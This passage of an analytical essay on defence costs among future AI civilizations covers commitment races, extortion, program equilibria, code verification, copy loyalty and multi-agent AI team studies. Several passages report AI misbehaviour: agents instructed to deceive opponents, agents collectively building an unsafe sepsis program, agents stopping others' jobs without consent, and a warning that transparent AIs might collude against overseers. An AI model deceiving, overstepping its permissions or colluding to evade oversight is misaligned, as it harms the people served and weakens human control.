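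An example with illustrative payoffs gives a rough idea of the loss. Two sides contest a prize of 10, and each can either lock in a demand for 6 or stay flexible. If only one locks in, the other accepts 4. If neither does, they split the prize evenly, and if both do, they fight a destructive war that leaves each with 1. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when each locks in a quarter of the time. Both then lock in, and so fight, one time in sixteen, and the expected loss is 5% of the prize. Most of this is destruction, which doesn't count towards the defence share, but the loss is larger than today's world military burden. Different payoffs could make it much larger or smaller.

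A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid a commitment race by not modelling its rival until it had made its own commitment. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made the weaker claim that the method could stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

Another proposed answer is a policy of never letting threats benefit those who make them. Anyone who knows that an agent has this policy has no reason to threaten it. In the discussion under *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni replies that this deters only those who know about the policy in time. A rival that expected a different policy may already have committed to the threat.

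### Extortion

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill are optimistic about trade between groups with different values, partly because superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. But they also discuss how threats could undermine that optimism. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources.

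In the contest model, extortion raises the contestable fraction κ, because κ then includes whatever a victim would give up to stop an attacker from destroying something, as well as what the attacker could seize and keep. Alice can carry out her threat at home with her own resources, so stronger defences around Bob's property won't protect him. He would have to stop her from making the threat or be ready to attack her, and either could take a lot of resources.

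Threats also break the assumption that value is proportional to the resources left over after defence. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views bad things weigh more than good ones. On those views, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel out most of the value of the future. People who refuse on moral grounds to make threats could also lose most of what they own to people who are willing to make them.

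A law against extortion would be the natural remedy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last. A group that expects to gain from threats has little reason to agree to such a law. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say they haven't studied the subject closely. There is little public writing about it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

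### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for agreements that make a clash less damaging without deciding who should give way. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would have behaved without the agreement.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. Swerving always gives the second player more, so they would never choose to concede. But conceding gives the two players 8 in total, compared with 6 in any other outcome that avoids a crash.

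The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" in secret, and bind themselves to certain real moves and payments depending on what they wrote. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, change as follows:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
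| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually swerves and the first gives back 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides the outcome, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which move is better in any situation, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and nobody ends up worse off. Ordinary bargaining is so hard because the players have to agree on who would have won, and here they don't. The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally.

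Such agreements aren't always available. In a version of Chicken where nobody can concede, every outcome except the crash gives the players the same combined payoff, so payments between them can't improve the outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could sell a contract to an outsider. Whenever both wrote "dare", they would avoid the crash and pay the outsider the amount they would have lost in it. But the last two powers in a region would have no outsider to sell to.

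Most games that allow one safe improvement allow several, and the players may disagree about which to use. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among them, because a payment can shift gains from one player to the other.

A surrogate goal is a way to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose an agent cares about its inhabited space stations. It could build a successor that also hates a certain kind of useless statue, slightly more than it hates losing a station. An extortionist would then threaten to build statues. The successor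 would give in just as often as the original agent would have, so the extortionist would lose nothing. But if the extortionist carried out the threat, it would build statues instead of destroying stations.

A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats but not the amount extorted, because the agent would still hand over what was demanded whenever it gave in. DiGiovanni thinks the goal may have to be in place before the agent makes any other bargaining commitments. A developer could accidentally rule it out, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt the goal.

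DiGiovanni also describes agreements to fight a simulated war instead of a real one. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, and if they can't agree, they accept the result of the simulation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a more general version for agents that bargain through computer programs. When the programs' demands would clash, they renegotiate to reach an outcome that is better for both. Agents may demand more, however, once they know that a clash will do them little harm. To guard against this, DiGiovanni suggests cooperating only with agents whose demands would have been the same without the agreement.

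These remedies would prevent the destruction of a war, but not necessarily the spending on arms. They aim to preserve each side's bargaining power, and a simulated war would presumably be based on the weapons each side really had. They could even increase arms spending. In the contest model, the prospect of a war that would destroy 90% of output held the share spent on arms down to about 9%. If the parties replaced that war with a simulation that destroyed nothing, and bargained on the basis of its result, the share would go back up to 50%.

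## Whether agents can verify each other's code

A binding promise prevents an arms race only if the other side can tell that it is binding. Game theorists have worked out what agents could achieve if each read the other's program before acting, and their results are far more favourable to peace than those of ordinary game theory. But these results depend on each agent running the program it showed, which rivals might find harder to verify than anything in the code itself.

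### Programs that read each other

Disarmament can have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

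In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but so are two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. With these copies, each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program instead, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. The players can therefore sustain cooperation without a court to enforce it or a second round in which to retaliate.

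This program is very fragile. Critch notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Civilizations that developed separately would be unlikely to have identical code, so they would need a program that can recognise when a program with different code will cooperate.

### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

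It's less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches fail and both defect. Critch saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider the question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. In fact the two programs cooperate. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument then goes like this:

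1. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof of P. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the proof system can establish this much from FairBot's code.
2. Logicians know how to construct a statement S that means "if S has a proof, then P is true".
3. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Combining that with S itself gives a proof of P.
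4. By step 1, P is then true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
5. Step 4 is exactly what S states, and we have just proved it. So S has a proof.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together prove P. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Steps 2 to 6 prove Löb's theorem: for any statement P, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. The same reasoning works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, because it uses only what the programs do.

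Whether a program looks for proof of cooperation or proof of defection matters a great deal. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" throughout the argument shows that each program finds a proof that the other will defect.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Agents that keep the peace with one another might therefore still attack anyone who couldn't retaliate.

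No real machine can search every possible proof, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that each search only proofs of up to k characters still cooperate if k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put results of this kind into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

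A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies it. Each nested simulation then has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about twenty on average. The innermost program cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it earns 1.1 points on average instead of the 2 it would earn from mutual cooperation. Cooperation is harder to achieve in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives a three-player game in which Oesterheld's program can't achieve full cooperation, though a version whose players share random numbers can.

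Agents that can read each other's code still have to settle who gets what. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could make itself alone. Those outcomes include very lopsided deals.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Proof-based cooperation has so far worked only between programs designed for it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Programs analysed the code so poorly that the top three places went to ones that ignored it and played at random. Language models offer another approach, since they can read an unfamiliar program and judge roughly what it will do.

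*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

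Newer models would probably do better, but the accuracy needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a reader trusts a cooperator 88% of the time and wrongly trusts a defector 12% of the time. With Critch's payoffs, cooperating scores 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average, and defecting scores 0.12 × 3 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.24. Cooperating scores higher as long as the error rate is below 25%. If a lone defector got 99 points instead of 3, as it might by conquering a neighbour that had disarmed, the error rate would have to be below 1%. A rival might also try to fool the reader, which the people who wrote the 239 programs weren't trying to do.

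Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same model, Kimi-K2, but some were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deceit, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. Before each round, the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only moderately to the others. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later, when the agents relied on what they had already seen.

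The researchers then simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their score took over from any starting mix. So being able to read each other's code didn't reliably lead to honesty, even among agents built on the same model.

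Glass's game is closer to first contact between civilizations. He imagines two species meeting in deep space, one so far ahead that it can read the other's intentions and take whatever it wants. In his tournament, one player reads the other's strategy, a short document in plain English, and then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided what each of nine strategies would do when paired with the other eight and with a copy of itself.

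The winning strategy shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it, and eight of the nine did. The strategy of always taking finished last, and only the strategy of always sharing shared with it. With a sum of 60 and the diminishing value of wealth that Glass assumes, receiving one share makes up for giving about five, so a strategy benefits from looking trustworthy.

Two of the cooperative strategies still took from each other, even though each could read the other's code perfectly. One refuses to share with agents that are easily exploited, because exploiters benefit from them. The other punishes anyone who would take from a harmless cooperator. They clashed for much the same reason as Kokotajlo's two AIs, which both punished bullies but defined bullying differently.

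Glass's scores also count both roles, the stronger civilization that decides and the weaker one that doesn't. A civilization that was sure of always being the stronger one would score highest by taking everything. Conditional sharing scores highest if strong civilizations expect to meet a stronger one that will judge them by their record.

Most rivals would see less of each other's code than the players in these games do. Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency by giving each program the probability of each opponent it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much evolved. They see this mainly as a danger, because AI systems that can read one another might collude against the people overseeing them.

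### Proving what a program will do

In all these games, the rules guarantee that the program shown to the other players is the one that plays, and that the players own nothing outside the game. Inspectors of a real agent would have no such guarantees. They would have to establish that the agent's code would make it keep the agreement, that the agent is actually running this code, and that it has no copies, factories or weapons hidden elsewhere.

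There is no general method for verifying even the code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and launch an attack if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether it will attack, an inspector must know whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no method can determine this for every calculation.

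The theorem matters less than it seems to, because it covers all programs, including deliberately baffling ones. An agent that wants a deal can design its code so that its good behaviour can be proved, and supply the proof with the code. Its rivals can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't supply one. They only have to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one, and they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program that has itself been verified, and that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

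Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). The effort of writing proofs may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle to verifying properties of ordinary software.

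The proofs establish only narrow properties, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, places where testing programs feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for inputs under 64 megabytes. A library with such a proof could still give wrong answers, and a real chip could behave differently from the model.

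"Never prepares an attack" is also harder to define than "never crashes". The definition would have to cover every machine that could serve as a weapon, including those nobody has invented yet, without forbidding mining or transport. If the definition had a gap, a valid proof that an agent's code met it wouldn't rule out an attack.

Learned systems are even harder to verify. Inspectors could read every number in a neural network, but the numbers come from training, and no document specifies what they are supposed to compute. Inspectors could instead prove something about a small program that screens the network's outputs, for example that no order reaches a shipyard without both sides' approval. This would be much easier than proving a claim about the network's goals, but it would protect the other side only if the network had no other way of getting ships built.

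### Hidden code and hidden weapons

An agent could easily show inspectors peaceful code while running something else. A chip can sign a statement of what software it has loaded, and companies already use such signatures to check distant servers. But an agent that makes its own chips could make one that signs false statements, so the inspectors would have to examine the hardware or supply it themselves. They would also have to stay, because the agent could change its code as soon as they left.

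Hidden arsenals are a bigger problem, because inspecting an agent's code can't rule them out. The agent might not even have to lie. It could build a secret fleet, put another program in charge of it, and erase its own memory of having done so. Its rivals could then read its entire mind and find only goodwill.

Ruling out a secret weapons factory requires searching physical space. Suppose there is one such factory, and inspectors search a random tenth of all possible sites each year. If the factory needs 22 years to build a decisive force, they have a 90% chance of finding it in time. If it needs only two years, the chance falls to 19%, and restoring it to 90% would require searching 68% of all sites each year. Inspection is therefore cheap when an arsenal is slow to build or hard to hide, but factories that could copy themselves quickly would make it expensive.

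Civilizations can also disarm only so far, because inspectors might miss some weapons. If inspectors could overlook an arsenal worth 0.1% of a civilization's resources, and the other side wanted ten times as much to be safe, the other side would have to keep arms worth 1% of those resources.

### Faked good faith and a jointly built successor

However clever an agent is, it can't produce a valid mathematical proof of a false statement if the proof system is sound, and a correct checker will reject an invalid proof. But it could still mislead a rival by proposing a definition of "attack" with a loophole that the rival overlooks, or by offering a true proof about code that it doesn't run. The concern that a clever agent could fake evidence of its good faith is strongest when the evidence is physical, or when one side is much more capable than the other.

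The parties could avoid having to prove what kind of agents they are by jointly building a successor, which Dai expected to be much easier to check. They would agree on a design that is easy to prove things about and build it at a site they both monitor. Then they would hand over their resources to the successor in small instalments and finally shut themselves down.

Transferring resources in instalments limits what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose two equal powers hold 50 units each and take turns handing one unit at a time to a shared successor. Whoever stops first is ahead of the other by at most one unit. Once each has handed over more than a third of its holdings, the successor has more than either of them and could force both to hand over the rest.

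This works for resources that each side knows about. But if one of them secretly kept back 10 of its 50 units, the successor would end up with 90. If both then put all their resources into arms, the secret holder would have a 10% chance of winning a war in the contest model with decisiveness m = 1, and about 1% with m = 2. The successor wouldn't want to put everything into arms, so it would have to search for hidden reserves or keep enough weapons to deal with them.

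The construction site is also vulnerable, because each side has to trust its own instruments and the more capable side might put a flaw in the design that the other can't detect.

### What verification costs

Inspectors, their instruments and the time inspections take all count towards the defence share. If two rivals would otherwise each spend 2.5% of their resources on arms, an inspection scheme that let them disarm completely would be worthwhile if it used 1% of each rival's resources, but not if it used 3%. Rivals with little to fight over might use fewer resources by staying lightly armed than by checking on each other.

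Checking code should take fewer resources than physical inspection. The parties can check a proof once and rely on it for every copy of the same program, though each new version needs a new proof. Physical inspection has to continue for as long as anyone could cheat. If the number of places to search grows in proportion to a civilization's resources, inspection takes the same share of those resources however rich the civilization becomes.

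An agent that lets a rival read its code also reveals the worst terms it would accept, and perhaps flaws that an attacker could use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, are a partial remedy. An agent might use one to prove that its secret code obeys a treaty, but it would still have to let inspectors into its factories.

### Trust without a trusted party

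Bitcoin lets strangers keep a shared record of payments without trusting any one party. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) worked out what this costs. Anonymous computers compete to add each new block of transactions to the record, and one of them wins a reward about every ten minutes. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent entries and spend the same money twice.

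Let N be the number of units of computing power, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and p the reward per block. Anyone can join, so computers keep joining until their costs use up the reward:

Nc = p

An attacker has to run A times as much computing power as the honest participants, with A greater than 1, for the time it takes to add t blocks. This costs AtNc. If a successful attack is worth V, the record is safe only if

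AtNc > V

Replacing Nc with p gives

p > V/(At)

In Budish's main case, the cheapest attack costs about 20 block rewards, so the reward for every block must be at least 5% of the amount an attacker could steal, or 720% of that amount a day. Making it unprofitable to steal $1 billion would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and doubling the amount at stake would double the cost.

Ordinary security is much cheaper because it doesn't rely only on the guards who are present. A bank robber also faces the police and prison, and an invader faces reinforcements and retaliation as well as the soldiers at the border. One police force can protect many banks, as long as criminals don't attack them all at once. Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that has only guards and so needs a great many of them.

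Security costs far less if attackers lose their equipment or deposits as well as what they spent on the attack. Budish estimates that this would cut the cost for Bitcoin by a factor of about 2,500. Security against a $100 billion theft would then cost just over $100 billion a year instead of two and a half times the world's annual output.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, studied when a system can confiscate an attacker's deposit without harming honest participants. They found a scheme that works if the attacker holds less than two thirds of all deposits and messages arrive within a known time. If there is no limit on delays, an attacker with a third of the deposits can cash out before others learn of the attack. The speed of light makes delays between stars predictable, but deposits would have to stay locked for years.

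Budish's extreme figures don't apply to rival AI powers, which would probably know who their rivals were and could retaliate and seize property. The figures are also high partly because an attack on Bitcoin takes only hours, so the defenders have to spend a sum comparable to the value at stake every few hours. If a conquest were instead worth one year of the defender's output, and an attacker had to match the defender's military spending for ten years to succeed, then by the same formula the defender would have to spend 10% of its output each year.

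The resources spent on protection could still be proportional to the value at stake wherever agents have no common enforcer and a cheat can escape with its gains. If that value grows with the civilization, protecting it would take the same share of resources at any size, as arms do in the contest model. Agents that can copy themselves add a further difficulty, because one agent could pose as thousands. Votes among them would have to depend on something scarce, such as energy or deposits, which is how blockchains deal with false identities.

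A treaty-enforcing AI could act as a trusted party, which Bitcoin lacks, and so bring back the savings of ordinary policing. A hundred agents would need 4,950 mutual inspections to check one another in pairs, but only 100 inspections if each checked a shared enforcer instead. The enforcer could also protect many agreements with one reserve of force, as long as they didn't all break down at once. It would still have to search for hidden factories, and a larger territory would require more searching.

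## Copying: guarding within a civilization and attacks on software

Treaties and inspections deal with other powers, but a civilization also has to guard against its own members. On the broad count, humans put far more labour into this than into their armies. A civilization whose members were copies of one another might save most of that labour. But its members would also be software, which an enemy could steal or alter without a physical attack.

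### Why humans watch one another

Employers watch workers because the two want different things. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, a worker keeps adding effort until

c = r(v − z)

where c is what a little more effort costs the worker, r is how much that effort lowers the risk of dismissal, v is the value of having the job, and z is the value of being out of work. Hiring supervisors raises r, and paying more raises v. A worker who cared about the result as much as the employer did would make the effort anyway.

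The American trucking industry shows the difference. Before companies installed trip recorders, drivers who owned their trucks competed successfully with company fleets on the runs where drivers' and companies' interests differed most. Company drivers liked to drive fast and take long breaks, and the company paid for the fuel and the wear. Owner-drivers paid these costs themselves, so nobody had to watch them. Once the recorders let companies see how fast their drivers had gone, owner-drivers lost a significant part of the market. The recorders reported only after a trip had ended, so companies could use them only for guarding, not for directing trucks.

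Police forces exist because some citizens would gain by stealing, and much of an army's chain of command exists because most soldiers would rather not die. Rulers also have to worry that their soldiers might prefer a different ruler.

### What copying could remove

Shulman's 2010 paper describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. A government could put thousands of copies through staged situations, examine their software directly, and employ that emulation only if the copies stayed loyal. It could then employ a billion copies of the emulation it had tested, whereas a human security service has to vet each guard separately and can do so only a few times at most.

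AI designers could go further and choose the AIs' motives. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says a future dictator might not need surveillance, because citizens could be guaranteed never to rebel. He also imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Internal order that requires little spending could therefore preserve a terrible government as easily as a good one.

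Bowles and Jayadev's figures for 2002 give a rough idea of how much guarding could go:

| Group | Share of US labour force | Would copies with one goal need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 15.7% | Only to coordinate work |
| Unemployed people and prisoners | about 5.4% | No |
| Police, guards, courts and prisons | about 3.5% | Only against outsiders |
| Military | 1.5% | Only against outsiders |

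The first two rows make up about four fifths of the broad count. If different groups of copies shared a society, they would still need police and courts to handle disputes and crimes between them, so roughly 5% would remain. If the whole civilization consisted of copies of one agent, only the military's 1.5% would remain, and only if the civilization had rivals. These are shares of human workers, so they are a better guide to which kinds of guarding depend on conflicting goals than to how much energy or computation a civilization of software would use. They also leave out the work of keeping the copies loyal.

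### Keeping copies alike

Copies may not keep the goals they start with. Damaged data or learning could cause value drift, an unplanned change in an agent's goals over time or across copies.

Damaged data is relatively easy to repair if a civilization keeps copies. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of corruption between checks. If the civilization keeps nine copies of the bit and restores whichever value the majority has, the chance of an error falls to about one in 80 million. More copies would lower it further. This figure holds only if the copies fail independently, which is one reason to store them far apart.

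Learning is harder to deal with, because an agent has to change to learn. Shulman's remedy of regularly deleting copies and starting fresh ones loses whatever the old copies had learned about their jobs. If a new copy needs one day to catch up, relearning takes 1% of its time when it runs for 100 days and 10% when it runs for ten. 10% is several times today's world military burden. A civilization could replace police and soldiers often and let engineers run for longer, but the engineers would then be the most likely to drift.

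Another method is to let copies learn, then check them against the stored original, as MacAskill proposed for treaty-enforcing AIs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman developed this idea in *AGI and Lock-in*. The original wouldn't have drifted, but it might not understand what its successors had become after centuries of learning. Checking could also take a lot of resources, because copies that learn different things each have to be examined separately.

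The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubted that a mind's values are stored in a small file that engineers can keep fixed while the rest of the mind changes. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences might be expensive. Replacing everyone with copies of a single version would avoid this but slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what specialised copies have learned into one mind.

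Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from shared values. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated emulations from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same system among copies would take little extra effort. He expected shared values to make organisations somewhat larger than they are today, but saw no reason for them to extend to a whole civilization. This is a good argument against assuming that every society of copies becomes a superorganism, but a weaker one about the share of resources spent on defence, because someone has to enforce property rights.

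Drift is more dangerous when copies drift together than when they drift separately. If one copy in a million drifted each year in a population of a trillion, there would be a million rebels a year, but loyal copies would outnumber them by almost a million to one and could deal with them easily. If the same experience changed every copy in the same way, there would be no loyal majority to notice the change. The civilization would have to rely on its stored originals, and on the changed copies being willing to wake them.

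Experiments with today's AI agents show that copies can respond alike to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose which of two destinations to send their requests to. A group could finish all eight jobs only if it sent at least six requests to one destination and at least two to the other. When all nine agents saw the same number, they tended to make the same choice, and none of 24 groups running a model called Sol finished all eight jobs. When each agent saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups did. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) similarly found that a shared forecast about other drivers led many agents to react the same way when choosing a route. Neither experiment changed the agents' goals, but both suggest that copies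 can't be treated as independent checks on one another.

### Copies with different interests

Even without any drift in their values, two exact copies can want incompatible things if their goals refer to themselves. Copies of an agent that wants the galaxy to contain more libraries all share a goal, but copies of an agent that wants to rule the galaxy are rivals, because each wants to be the ruler. MacAskill's Politburo of Stalins would be stable only if each Stalin cared more about the regime than about being in charge of it.

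Shulman suggests that agents might remove this conflict themselves. An emulation that makes two copies and cares equally about both would want them to care equally about each other, so it has a reason to alter their motives before they start work. This would be much easier with new copies than with ones that already had something to lose. An agent that wanted to rule might still refuse, because the change would make its copies less like itself.

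### What teams of AI agents do

Agents that share a goal won't necessarily act well together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained to behave well individually could do unethical things as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

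In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to put first. Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs whose sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. For two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. So the study gives no clear reason to expect the problem to disappear or grow as models improve.

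Each coder mostly kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to fix the harm when they found it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well. Letting agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a document setting out what safety required.

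A kind of supervisor therefore came back, even though all the agents shared a goal and none were shirking. This supervisor guards against mistakes, and that work wouldn't normally count towards the defence share. But a civilization in which each copy checks only its own part would also be easier to attack, because an intruder could tamper with something that no copy thought it had to inspect.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which made the agents more like copies whose situations had put them in conflict. In one environment, four to sixteen users shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible outcome, while a single agent serving everyone reached 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that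 did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Agents in teams running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so some of it may have shifted resources from less important jobs to more important ones. Still, copies of one model that served different people took resources from each other.

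Simple changes were often enough for teams to match or beat a single agent. In a simulated clinic, three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the budget environment, adding a leader told to put the most valuable work first helped teams of every size, though the largest teams still did worse than a single agent.

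Like the civilizations in question, these teams are made up of copies, but they lack most of the civilizations' other features. Each agent worked from its own record of events and could not read the others' thoughts, messages sometimes arrived after a decision, and the agents had no chance to redesign themselves or their organisation. The studies are evidence that identical minds can coordinate badly, as Overcoming Bias had argued, but the remedies took so few resources that a civilization with thousands of years to find better ones might need very little. The studies provide almost no evidence about value drift over long periods, because none of the agents ran for long enough.

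### Armies on demand

Copying also lets a civilization raise an army faster. The United States took years to build up its forces for the Second World War, partly because it had to train soldiers and convert factories. A civilization of software could copy trained soldiers onto computers that had been running civilian workers, such as accountants. It would still need weapons, but if civilian robots and power stations could serve as weapons, most of the conversion might take only hours.

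A civilization like this could keep almost no standing army, but whether that is safe depends on how much warning it gets of an attack. If an attack arrives a year after its first sign and mobilization takes a day, a peacetime army is a waste. If the attack arrives within an hour, the defences have to be running all the time. When both sides can mobilize quickly, standing armies are less necessary but surprise attacks are easier to prepare, so fast mobilization could raise or lower the defence share.

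Copying would make disarmament harder to verify. Inspectors would find no soldiers to count, but civilian machines could run copies of military software, so a treaty would have to restrict those machines, perhaps by building them to reject such software. Copying could also make it easier to seize power within a civilization. A human plotter needs many supporters, but a plotter who controlled the copying system might need only one disloyal file and enough hardware to run it. Even if guards no longer had to watch the population, they would still have to protect the stored originals and the machines that copy them.

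Copies may also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which one side can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than the ordinary deletion and replacement of copies. To recover, the population would have to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If it doubled every three weeks, as it might in the very fast economies Shulman considers, this would take about ten weeks. To deter such an attacker, a rival would have to threaten something the attacker couldn't easily replace, such as its territory or its chance of achieving its goals.

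### Conquest by subversion

A successful cyberattack could amount to conquest for a civilization of software. The attacker might take over machines and minds through a flaw in their code, without damaging anything. It could then alter the captured minds so that they worked willingly, whereas a conqueror of humans gets land, factories and people who may refuse to work.

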